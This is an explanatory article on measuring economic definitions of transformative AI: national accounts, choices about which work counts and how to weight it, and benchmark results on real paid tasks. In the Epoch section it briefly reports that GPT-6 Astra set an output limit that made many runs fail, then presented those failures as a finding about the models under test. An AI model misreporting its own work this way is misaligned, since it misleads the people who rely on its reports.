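# Can economic-value definitions of transformative AI be measured?

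## What the definitions say and what national accounts record

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most mental work. Neither term has an agreed test. Several of the best-known definitions use an economic test based on how much valuable work AI can do, how much of that work it does, or how fast the economy grows as a result. These economic-value definitions look easier to check than definitions based on intelligence, because statistical agencies already publish figures for wages, prices and output. The definition of AGI has also mattered financially, because the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, whose changing terms the software developer Simon Willison has traced, tied some of Microsoft's rights to the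 arrival of AGI.

Anyone judging whether AI has crossed such a threshold first needs to know what the definition means and what the published statistics contain.

### The wording

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the term "transformative AI" in 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The rough one is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either the agricultural or the industrial revolution. The detailed one offers three routes, any of which is enough:

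- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could perform the tasks that "currently (in 2016)" made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

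The middle route is the one a statistician could work with, because it specifies a date, a cost and a share. But Karnofsky called the detailed definition "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Two years later OpenAI, in its Charter, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify a cost or a date, or whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 give AGI less weight than the Charter did. Most people still quote the Charter's definition, and other organisations narrow it for their own purposes. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical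 work at expert level, including projects that take months. This excludes physical work, which is a large part of the economy.

Some versions use a share of tasks, such as the investor Vinod Khosla's definition of AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. If every job had the same number of tasks, AI could meet this definition by doing 64 percent of all tasks. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal report this version in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda, and point out that the list of tasks people do changes as machines take tasks over. Machines have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what people did for work in 1800. A share of tasks therefore has no fixed meaning without a dated list, which Karnofsky's "(in 2016)" is meant to provide.

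Growth-based definitions don't refer to tasks. The same draft mentions a threshold of 30 percent annual growth in real output, taken from an Open Philanthropy report and roughly ten times the average rate of the industrial age. METR lists a lower threshold, 10 percent growth in world GDP, which it traces to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years; at 10 percent it doubles in a little over seven, and at 30 percent in under three. The published agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), instead sets a threshold for growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in hours worked and capital. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that threshold as at least three to five times the historical average. If total factor productivity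 had been growing 1 percent a year, 3 percent growth would meet it.

### Capability, use and outcome

In their draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide the definitions into those about the technology and those about output. For measurement, it helps to add a third kind between them, about use. A capability measure records what AI can do in tests, a use measure records what people have it do in practice, and an outcome measure records what happens to the economy.

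The Charter's definition, Khosla's, and the middle route in Karnofsky's list are capability claims. Karnofsky says explicitly that AI that could do research unaided might never do so, because scientists working with it might go faster still. The growth thresholds and Karnofsky's rough definition are outcome claims. Hardly any well-known definition is plainly about use. The closest is another that METR lists, $100 billion in profits, since a company earns profits only when customers pay, though profit is a poor guide to how much work the customers hand over. The verb "automate" can refer to either capability or use. "AI has automated half of all tasks" can mean that AI could do those tasks, which a test would show, or that it does them, which would take a record of who did what.

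AI can meet one kind of definition in a given year without meeting others. Suppose AI becomes able to do, at the same cost as humans, the tasks that earned 60 percent of world wages in 2016. AI then meets the task-based condition in Karnofsky's definition. But if employers have handed over only a tenth of those tasks, use is still far below a threshold of one half, and if world output grows 4 percent that year, growth is far below the thresholds of 10 and 30 percent.

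A milder form of this gap is already visible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly among firms and consumers, but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all and the effect on productivity across the economy still looked small. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026.

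The outcome definitions can also be met before the Charter's. Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to include AI that outdoes people in only a few fields, as long as those fields matter enough, for instance because they speed up science. Such a system could cause very fast growth while people still did most paid work better than any machine.

The word "precipitates" also makes it hard to date when an outcome definition is met. Open Philanthropy, in a later note on what it meant by the term, said that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. Even perfect statistics in 1810 would have shown little of these effects. Karnofsky's rough definition can therefore be read as placing the threshold either before 1810 or decades after it.

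### What GDP counts

The growth definitions are based on gross domestic product (GDP), and the share-of-work definitions often use its prices. GDP is the sum of value added across a country's producers, and a producer's value added is its sales minus the inputs it buys from others. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, gives a simple example. A software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, writes a custom program with it, and sells the program to a client for $100.

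| | AI provider | Software firm | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $25 | $100 | $125 |
| Inputs bought | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| Value added | $25 | $75 | $100 |

Adding up sales would count the code generator twice, once on its own and once as part of the program, while adding up value added counts it only once. The $100 also equals what the final buyer spent and the income the work generated, which was $75 in pay and $25 in operating surplus (roughly profit before depreciation). BEA can therefore measure GDP through production, spending or income.

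These figures are nominal, or in current prices. To calculate real GDP, statisticians remove price changes by dividing spending by a price index called a deflator. Suppose that a year later the code generator has improved and the software firm sells two equally good programs at $50 each. Nominal GDP in this tiny economy is still $100. If the deflator shows that the price of a program has halved, real GDP is 100 divided by 0.5, or $200 in the first year's prices, and growth is 100 percent. But each custom program is a new product with no price from the previous year to compare it with. If the deflator therefore shows no change, measured growth is zero. The same sales would meet a 30 percent growth threshold in the first case but not in the second.

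The correction for price changes is usually modest for the whole economy. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts American growth at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in current dollars and 4.3 percent in real terms.

Deflators are harder to get right when the product itself improves. One remedy is hedonic adjustment, in which statisticians estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product, such as a computer's speed or memory, and remove the part of the price change explained by improvements in those characteristics. BEA already quality-adjusts its price index for packaged software, but a method that works for a word processor may not suit a system that produces finished work.

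GDP also omits, by design, consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a good is worth to its user and what the user pays. Someone who values a chatbot at $40 a month and pays $20 adds $20 to consumer spending and gets $20 of surplus. If the chatbot becomes free, the spending falls to zero and the surplus rises to $40. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a chapter in which Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that GDP misses digital goods with no price and quality improvements in personalised services.

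The other omission comes from the production boundary, the rule for which activities count as production. The boundary includes restaurant meals but excludes dinner cooked at home. If someone stops paying an accountant and fills in their tax return with a free AI system instead, that work moves outside the boundary and GDP falls by the amount of the fee.

Statisticians deal with some of this in satellite accounts, which they publish beside GDP. One type adds activity that GDP excludes. For example, BEA's *Special Topics* lists an account of household production that values unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care. The other type groups activity that GDP already includes but spreads across many industries. BEA's accounts put the digital economy at 10.0 percent of American GDP in 2022 and the marine economy at 1.8 percent. Such accounts can overlap, so adding them together could count some activity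 twice.

### Where AI sits in the accounts

AI has no satellite account and no line of its own in the main accounts. The tables behind American GDP have thousands of unevenly detailed product categories, and Highfill and colleagues found that none covers AI alone. They note that the tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but put all engineering services in a single category.

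BEA therefore records AI spending in different categories depending on the transaction, as the working paper's examples show. When a telephone company buys an AI customer-service program for $100, BEA records $100 of investment in software. When the company builds the same program in-house, BEA records $50 of investment in research and development and $50 in software. The $25 for the code generator is spending on a purchased service, an intermediate input that BEA doesn't count separately in final spending because the price of the finished program already covers it. Chips have their own manufacturing categories, which don't separate AI chips from other chips.

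The $25 is the only figure in the examples that belongs to AI alone. It is what the firm paid, not the value of the AI in the finished program, though Highfill and colleagues say it would be tempting to treat it as that value. If the generator saved weeks of labour, the gain should appear in the software firm's operating surplus, mixed with gains from every other source. The $25 would be the same whether the generator wrote a tenth of the code or nearly all of it. National accounts record payments between parties, so no amount of detail in them would show the share of work automated.

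Measuring the production of AI is a more modest aim, and BEA's economists think it feasible, with effort. They would start from chips, software, computer and data services, and research, then use outside data to estimate the AI part of each. The outside data are thin:

- Company reports from chipmakers such as Nvidia give revenue, but may not separate American production from foreign.
- A federal survey first asked firms about AI research spending in 2019, when 2,590 companies reported some, and has not asked consistently since.
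- Counts of data scientists and similar occupations include people who do no AI work.
- No agency collects prices specifically for AI products, so a real series would need deflators from private vendors.

Scope is also unsettled, since one could argue for or against counting data centre construction. New accounts often take years. In June, BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. In late November BEA still listed them as planned, now under the name "super intelligence", which a September executive order directed federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Two further BEA working papers on AI use, listed by title and date in New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026), examine whether an industry's AI intensity is linked to its productivity, costs and prices.

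Until the new statistics appear, economists use proxies for AI spending. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) uses investment in computers and software, and compares it with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. In the third quarter of 2026, the two contributions to GDP growth were about equal in size and opposite in sign. The proxy is rough because it includes office laptops and excludes data centre buildings. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom alone raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

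Both calculations concern the building of AI, and Furman leaves any productivity gain from its use out of the simulation. This matters for an outcome definition because data centres add to GDP while they are being built, before they are used. Part of the growth recorded during a boom is therefore not evidence that AI is doing people's jobs.

### The decisions that follow

Before anyone can say whether AI has crossed an economic threshold, someone has to settle the following, in roughly this order.

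1. Whether the claim concerns capability, use or outcome. A test score cannot settle a claim about growth.
2. Which work counts, as of what date, and whether to weight it by tasks, hours or wages.
3. What it takes to show that AI can do the work: how good the result must be, at what cost, and with how much human help.
4. How to find out which work AI does in practice, given that payments do not reveal it.
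5. Which deflator to use, and how to adjust it as AI products improve.
6. Whether to include free services, unpaid household work and government output, much of which has no market price.
7. Which economy-wide series to read, for which country or the world, and over how long. The choice of estimate matters too: BEA first put real growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 percent and then raised it to 4.3.
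8. What the threshold is to set in motion, and whether a false alarm or a missed one would do more harm.

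## Choosing which work counts and at what prices

The Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" doesn't specify whether to include physical work, which unit to add up, whether AI must do the work or only be able to do it, or what date the list of work should come from. Each of these choices can move AI's measured share from below half to above half without any change in AI.

### All work or digital work

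Many measures leave out physical work because language models can't do it, but researchers draw the boundary in different places. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's set of test tasks from real occupations, classifies a whole occupation as digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks are digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. It therefore excludes all the digital tasks in an occupation that scores 59 percent.

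*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) splits tasks into smaller activities. For example, it divides "Diagnose and repair heating systems" into diagnosis, which is digital, and repair, which isn't. On this basis, it estimates that purely digital activities take up 48.9 percent of American working time.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) counts the widest range of work. It forecasts how long AI would take to go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. It defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. Almost every job has a cognitive part under this definition, including a plumber's, who has to look at a leak and decide what to do next.

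When the threshold is one half, it matters a great deal which work counts. If Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga are right, AI could do every purely digital activity in the United States and still cover just under half of all working time. But if only digital work counts, AI would pass the threshold by doing digital activities that take up about 24 percent of all working time.

Including robots can also push an estimate of automatable work above half. *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (Ozimek, 2025) reports a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that existing AI and robots could automate 57 percent of American work hours if companies redesigned their workflows. The estimate for AI agents alone is 44 percent.

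### Tasks, hours, wages or value added

Researchers usually take their list of work from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. It records how often people do each task but not how long the task takes. Researchers have therefore weighted tasks by frequency or by workers' ratings of importance, or have counted "core" tasks as one and "supplemental" tasks as a half. None of these weights measures time. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as important, but they surely spend much longer cutting hair. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 48.9 percent figure is based partly on such importance ratings.

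In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) took each task's frequency from O*NET and had a language model judge, for every pair of tasks in an occupation, which takes longer on a single occasion. They then calculated durations that fit those rankings and add up to a seven-hour day. Workers in five occupations ranked tasks in a broadly similar order, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.66, but each group had only ten or eleven workers. The researchers had to drop part of the ranking to find any solution for 64 percent of occupations, so the time shares are rough.

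Even so, weighting tasks by working time changes the estimated share of a job that language models could speed up substantially. For massage therapists, such tasks, which include keeping treatment records, make up 44 percent of the task list but only 16 percent of working time. For forest and conservation workers, the figures are 29 percent and about 4 percent. For actuaries, the share rises from 37 percent to 89 percent, because analysing statistics and calculating premiums fill most of the day.

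Suppose a tiny economy employs actuaries at $60 an hour and massage therapists at $30, all full time, and AI takes over every one of those tasks. (This exaggerates, since speeding up a task is not the same as doing it.) The share of work automated is then:

| Workforce | Counting tasks | Weighting by hours | Weighting by wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actuary, one therapist | 41% | 53% | 65% |
| One actuary, two therapists | 41% | 40% | 53% |

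In the first economy, AI does "most" work when work is measured by hours or by wages, but not when it is measured by tasks. In the second, AI does "most" work only when it is measured by wages. The task count is the same in both because it doesn't depend on how many people hold each job.

Real data show the same effect. Dingel and Neiman (2020) found in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* that 37 percent of American jobs could be done entirely from home and that these jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages, so they paid about 1.24 times the average. If Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's digital activities paid a similar premium, they would account for 48.9 percent of hours but roughly 61 percent of wages. The comparison is loose, since one study classifies jobs and the other classifies activities, but it suggests that AI confined to a computer could pass one half when work is measured by wages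 without ever reaching one half when it is measured by hours.

Value added includes capital income as well as wages. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data in which labour received, on average, 80 percent of income in retail trade and 43 percent in agriculture. Switching from wages to value added therefore nearly doubles agriculture's weight relative to retail. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the value of AI's output with the energy it uses, weights each sector by its share of GDP. It then divides that share among occupations by employment, so a highly paid worker counts no more than a badly paid one in the same sector.

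Weighting work by wages fits the Charter's wording best, because wages are the closest thing to a market price for the work people do. Weighting by hours is better for estimating how many people AI could displace. Value added is a poor weight for either purpose, because part of it is already the return on machines.

### Possible, cheaper or done

AI may be able to do a task without saving anyone money, and companies may be slow to automate the tasks where it would. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite one study in which language models could in principle handle 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but recorded use of Anthropic's Claude covered only 33 percent. In another study they cite, only 23 percent of the computer-vision tasks that AI could do were worth automating. They argue against applying the 23 percent figure to digital work, because vision systems need cameras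 and custom hardware, while a digital task needs little more than a call to a model.

Davidson says AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the workflow would be profitable and would take organisations less than a year once they made it a priority. For AI to be able to *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. A single system that passes a test meets the first condition, but there may not be enough computing power to meet the second.

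Counting the tasks done by AI also requires a cut-off for when a task counts as done. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses a survey of American workers to estimate what share of the people who do each task use AI for it. That share is at least 20 percent for more than 40 percent of job tasks, but at least 50 percent for fewer than 3 percent of them. Knowing that people use AI for a task also doesn't tell us how much of it they still do themselves.

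Some work that AI could do may never be automated. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, models an economy in which AGI makes it feasible to do all valuable work with computing power. In the model, the economy automates all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, but may leave some inessential work to people indefinitely.

### The farming objection

In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), the computer scientist Julian Togelius argues that AI passing one half on a chosen measure wouldn't mean much. Once a technology outperforms people at most valuable work, Togelius writes, that work becomes less valuable and people find something else to do. Nobody a thousand years ago could have foreseen management consultants or rheumatologists. Similarly, a language model sent to the distant past would have little economic use, since it can't milk cows or harvest wheat. Whether a system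 counts as AGI would then depend on the period and the culture.

ParrotRobot (2025) illustrates this with English farming in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. More than half of the people in England used to work in agriculture, and machines have since taken over most of that work. But it would make no sense to say that farm machines now outperform people at most valuable work, because farming has become a small part of the economy.

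Jones and Tonetti estimated how much work machines had already automated by having ChatGPT list the tasks in several American sectors and label each one as automated or not, decade by decade. By their estimates, about a third of the tasks in private business were automated in 1950. In recent years the share has reached about half even in retail trade, the least automated sector they examined. They call their numbers very preliminary and the use of ChatGPT their weakest link. If the estimates are roughly right, machines have automated about half or more of the tasks in every sector examined, mostly without AI.

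The usual reply is to freeze the basket of work at a stated date, as Karnofsky did with 2016. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each cognitive task by the money people earned doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay earned while doing that task ÷ total pay earned

A person's pay for a task is the time they spend on it multiplied by their hourly pay. Threshing grain by hand has almost no weight because hardly anyone earned money from it in 2020, so the threshing done by combine harvesters doesn't count towards the threshold. If AI later makes a task nearly free, the task keeps its 2020 weight. Other base years are possible, and a forum summary of the same work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses 2022.

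ParrotRobot prefers to measure after the economy has adjusted, and would require AI to earn more than half of GDP. Another commenter, robo, objected that a technology can matter even if its share of the economy is small. In robo's example, someone in 1800 telephones 2025 to ask what share of the economy goes to mechanised farming and to top hats. Both shares are tiny, so the caller concludes that neither will matter. robo worried in particular about a world where AI did all remote work almost for free while manual work stayed expensive, in which case AI might not meet ParrotRobot's threshold.

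ParrotRobot replied that a frozen basket could be met by 50 years of normal growth, with people gradually writing more and better software. This is plausible, since Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have historically taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in private business each year. At that pace, machines would take over half of any fixed list in about 41 years. A ten-year deadline would solve this problem, because the same pace would cover only about 16 percent of the list in that time, and reaching half would be a clear break with the past.

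A deadline also limits the main drawback of freezing the basket, which is that it becomes outdated. A list drawn up in 1950 would include many typists and lift operators but no computer repairers. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem in their model by defining tasks broadly, so that a GPS-guided tractor is a new procedure for the old task of tilling the soil. Broad tasks stay relevant longer, but they are harder to test. An examiner can check whether AI prepares a particular tax return correctly, but not whether it can "manage money".

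Freezing the basket also leaves part of Togelius's objection unanswered. Togelius thinks it preposterous to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. The forum post *will we ever run out of new jobs* argues instead that displaced workers will have nowhere to go if AI learns unfamiliar tasks faster than people do. A list that excludes new tasks can't settle this disagreement, so a frozen basket needs a second list, of work that appeared after the base date. This need not be expensive, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $250 for the language-model rankings behind their time shares for 876 occupations.

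### The same price cut under different weights

The gap between frozen and up-to-date weights depends on how buyers respond when a task becomes cheaper. Suppose the economy consists of two tasks, A and B. Each costs $1 a unit, and buyers spend $50 on each. AI then takes over A completely and cuts its price to 10 cents. B still needs people and still costs $1.

The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. When the price of A falls to a tenth of B's, buyers take 10^*s* units of A for every unit of B. Multiplying by the price of A gives spending on A of 0.1 × 10^*s*, or 0.1^(1−*s*), for each dollar spent on B. A's share of all spending is therefore:

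0.1^(1−*s*) / (0.1^(1−*s*) + 1)

If total spending stays at $100, the results are:

| *s* | Units of A | Units of B | A's share, current weights | A's share, base-year weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 91 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 909 | 9 | 91% | 50% |

The AI is the same in all three rows, but its effect on spending depends on *s*. At *s* = 0, buyers need A and B in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so most of the money they save on A goes to B. At *s* = 1, they buy just enough extra A to offset its lower price, so their spending on A doesn't change. At *s* = 2, they switch so heavily to A that they spend more on it than before.

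The base-year share is always 50 percent because it depends only on what buyers spent before the price fell, and *s* affects only what they do afterwards. It measures AI's capability, as the share of the old basket that AI can now do. The current share measures the size of the AI-run part of today's economy. An analyst could also combine old prices with new quantities by mistake, which gives 50, 91 and 99 percent and measures neither AI's capability nor its part of today's economy.

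For the economy as a whole, the evidence suggests that *s* is below 1. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, while computing power grew enormously. They use 0.3 as their central value, which would put A's current share at 17 percent. Individual services may have different values, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga criticise using one value for both software and construction.

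But if 0.3 is roughly right, ParrotRobot's test is very hard to meet. Each time AI makes a task much cheaper, that task's share of spending shrinks, so AI could do most of the work in the 2020 basket and still earn far less than half of GDP. Davidson expects this too and attributes it to the Baumol effect, in which spending tends to shift towards work whose productivity improves slowly.

A chained index, such as the one BEA uses for real GDP, lies between the two. It updates the weights at each step and links the steps together. With *s* = 0, A's share of spending is 33 percent when its price has halved, 20 percent when it has fallen to a quarter, and 9 percent at a tenth, so a chained index would give the early price cuts more weight than the later ones. This suits measuring growth, but it produces a rate of change, not a share of work.

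Someone could chain automation itself by measuring the share of each year's paid human work that passed to AI and compounding the results. At 10 percent a year, the total would pass one half in the seventh year, reaching 52 percent. New tasks would enter automatically. But the 52 percent wouldn't refer to any actual list of work that an outsider could check.

### A template

A definition specific enough to measure could take this form:

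> By [deadline], AI [can do / can do at no more than the cost of people / does] at least [share] of the [digital / paid] work that people did in [place] in [base year], weighted by [hours / wages].

Each term then needs a rule. Here is one possible set, for the claim that AI does at least half of the work that people in the United States were paid to do in 2025:

| Item | Example rule |
|---|---|
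| Scope | All paid work, physical and digital |
| List of work | A named version of O*NET, with tasks split into their smallest activities |
| Weights | Pay that people earned on each activity in 2025 |
| Standard | The fraction of each activity that AI completes without a person doing it |
| Quality | At least as good as the typical paid result in 2025 |
| Attribution | Only activities in which a learned model is central |
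| Vanished work | Stays in the total and counts as not automated |
| New work | A separate figure, updated every year |
| Threshold and deadline | 50 percent by the end of 2035 |

The attribution rule follows *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which records separately whether technology could automate a task and whether AI is central to automating it, because conventional software and robotics account for many cases. If a company abolishes a form, the rule on vanished work keeps the task of filling it in from counting as work that AI has taken over.

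For a capability definition, the standard would instead be whether AI could do the activity, after at most a year of adaptation, for no more than people were paid to do it in 2025. McKinsey's 57 percent would not show that either version had been met, because it is a share of hours rather than pay, includes robots whether or not a learned model is central to them, and has no cost limit.

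## Testing which paid work AI can do

A capability definition requires an estimate of how much paid work AI could do if employers chose to use it. Researchers make this estimate from a sample of tasks. They obtain a professional's version of each task, have an AI system attempt the same task, grade the results, and weight the grades to calculate a share of work. Four recent tests differed at almost every step.

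### Four samples of work

For *GDPval*, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP and picked about five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, based on their own work, and supplied a finished product for each task. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the unlabelled human and AI versions and picked the better one or called it a tie.

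Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started instead with jobs that clients had already paid for. Their *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) is a joint project of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

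Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, explain that professionals wrote its 480 tasks and that the model has to find the relevant documents among files from unrelated clients and projects. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a particular breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. A language model grades the answers against a rubric, a list of points a good answer must contain.

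For the Epoch Automation Reports, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own office work (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design and planning research. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help. To assess the work, Epoch used a rubric of the points on which it would judge a member of staff.

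| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents | Epoch Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals, from their own work | Past freelance projects | Professionals, then made harder | Epoch's regular work |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) | 11 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours | – |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | Experts compare with human work | Language model with a rubric | Rubric for staff work |
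| Tools | Web search and code for OpenAI's models; the ordinary Claude website for Claude | Linux desktop with over 30 programs (July 2026) | 79 tools, no web access | Workspace and Google account |
| Best result | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 65% of rubric items (October 2026) |

The last step, weighting, gets the least attention. The headline scores for GDPval and RLI count every task equally. Since GDPval's public set has five tasks for each occupation, an occupation with millions of workers counts the same as a small one. On RLI, a one-hour logo would count as much as the 60 hours of earbud animation. Scale Labs also publishes the total price of the projects that AI completes, which is closer to a share of pay.

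### How one model scored 71 percent and 2.5 percent

When Brand and Burnham compared three of the tests in February 2026, the top scores were 74 percent on GDPval, 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 4 percent on RLI. Differences between models can't explain much of this spread, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professional on 71 percent of GDPval tasks but only 2.5 percent of RLI projects, though it ran at a very high reasoning setting on GDPval and a medium one on RLI.

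Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval and APEX-Agents tasks mostly involve producing text and office documents. RLI tasks mostly involve producing images, video, sound and 3D models, which AI models are generally weaker at. RLI's designers chose this work partly because they wanted results that evaluators could judge by looking or listening.

Brand and Burnham also point to length, since the average RLI project took a professional about four times as long as the average GDPval task. Later results make this explanation less convincing. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped RLI projects by how long the human work had taken, and models did no worse on the long ones. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art work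 that would take a person hours.

APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet its top score was far below GDPval's, partly because its makers used language models to help make the tasks harder. Harder tasks are useful for comparing models, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But 30 percent is a poor estimate of how much of a banker's or lawyer's work AI can do, because a sample chosen for difficulty will usually give too low a figure.

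The scores also differ in what they count. GDPval's 74 percent consists of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties against a professional. Epoch's 65 percent is the average share of rubric items that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met, and work can meet most items and still be useless. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test.

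AI can meet 65 percent of the rubric items without completing any task acceptably. Suppose a task has ten items, all essential, and AI has a 65 percent chance of meeting each one independently. It will then meet all ten about 1 percent of the time. If the chance for each item rises to 90 percent, it will meet all ten about 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 90 percent of the time. Real items aren't independent or equally important, but the pattern should roughly hold. A rubric score can therefore rise for years while the share of tasks completed acceptably stays near zero, and then that share can rise very quickly.

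Epoch also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try and Epoch now partly automates it. Dropping it makes sense in a test of what AI still can't do, but is a mistake when measuring the share of work AI can do, because removing each task AI masters will always keep that share near zero. If Epoch had kept the chart, AI would presumably have been able to do one task in twelve instead of none in eleven.

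Newer models haven't yet changed the result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for employees. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used another new test, GDPx. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement, though still overrated. GDPx can be used to rank models but not to estimate the share of all work they can do, because its makers deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. They chose 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and trading. They argue that many tasks can't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2, which is a reasonable basis for choosing tasks if the aim is to follow the best models.

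### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

RLI's best automation rate rose from 2.5 percent at its launch in October 2025 to 15.8 percent by July 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 held the top score. Clark (2026), in the 6 July issue of the newsletter *Import AI*, number 464, gives an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. These figures fit 35 successes out of 218, and the later 15.8 percent fits 38 out of 240, so the team seems to have finished the test afterwards and found three more successes.

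Better models explain only part of the rise since October, because the team also gave them more time, money and software. In the first round, models had one hour and up to $30 of computing per project, on machines with little of the relevant software installed. In July they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one, and more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run and would otherwise have hit the limit on many projects. A second AI system inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the model revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out.

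Separating the two causes would require running an old model with the new equipment, so the published results allow only a rough guess. Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75 percent, even though the team had already extended the time limit and added software. In July, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 6.3, 8.3 and 15.8 percent under similar conditions, except that Fable 5 had a larger budget. This suggests that better models account for much of the improvement, though these results don't show how much the AI reviewer contributed.

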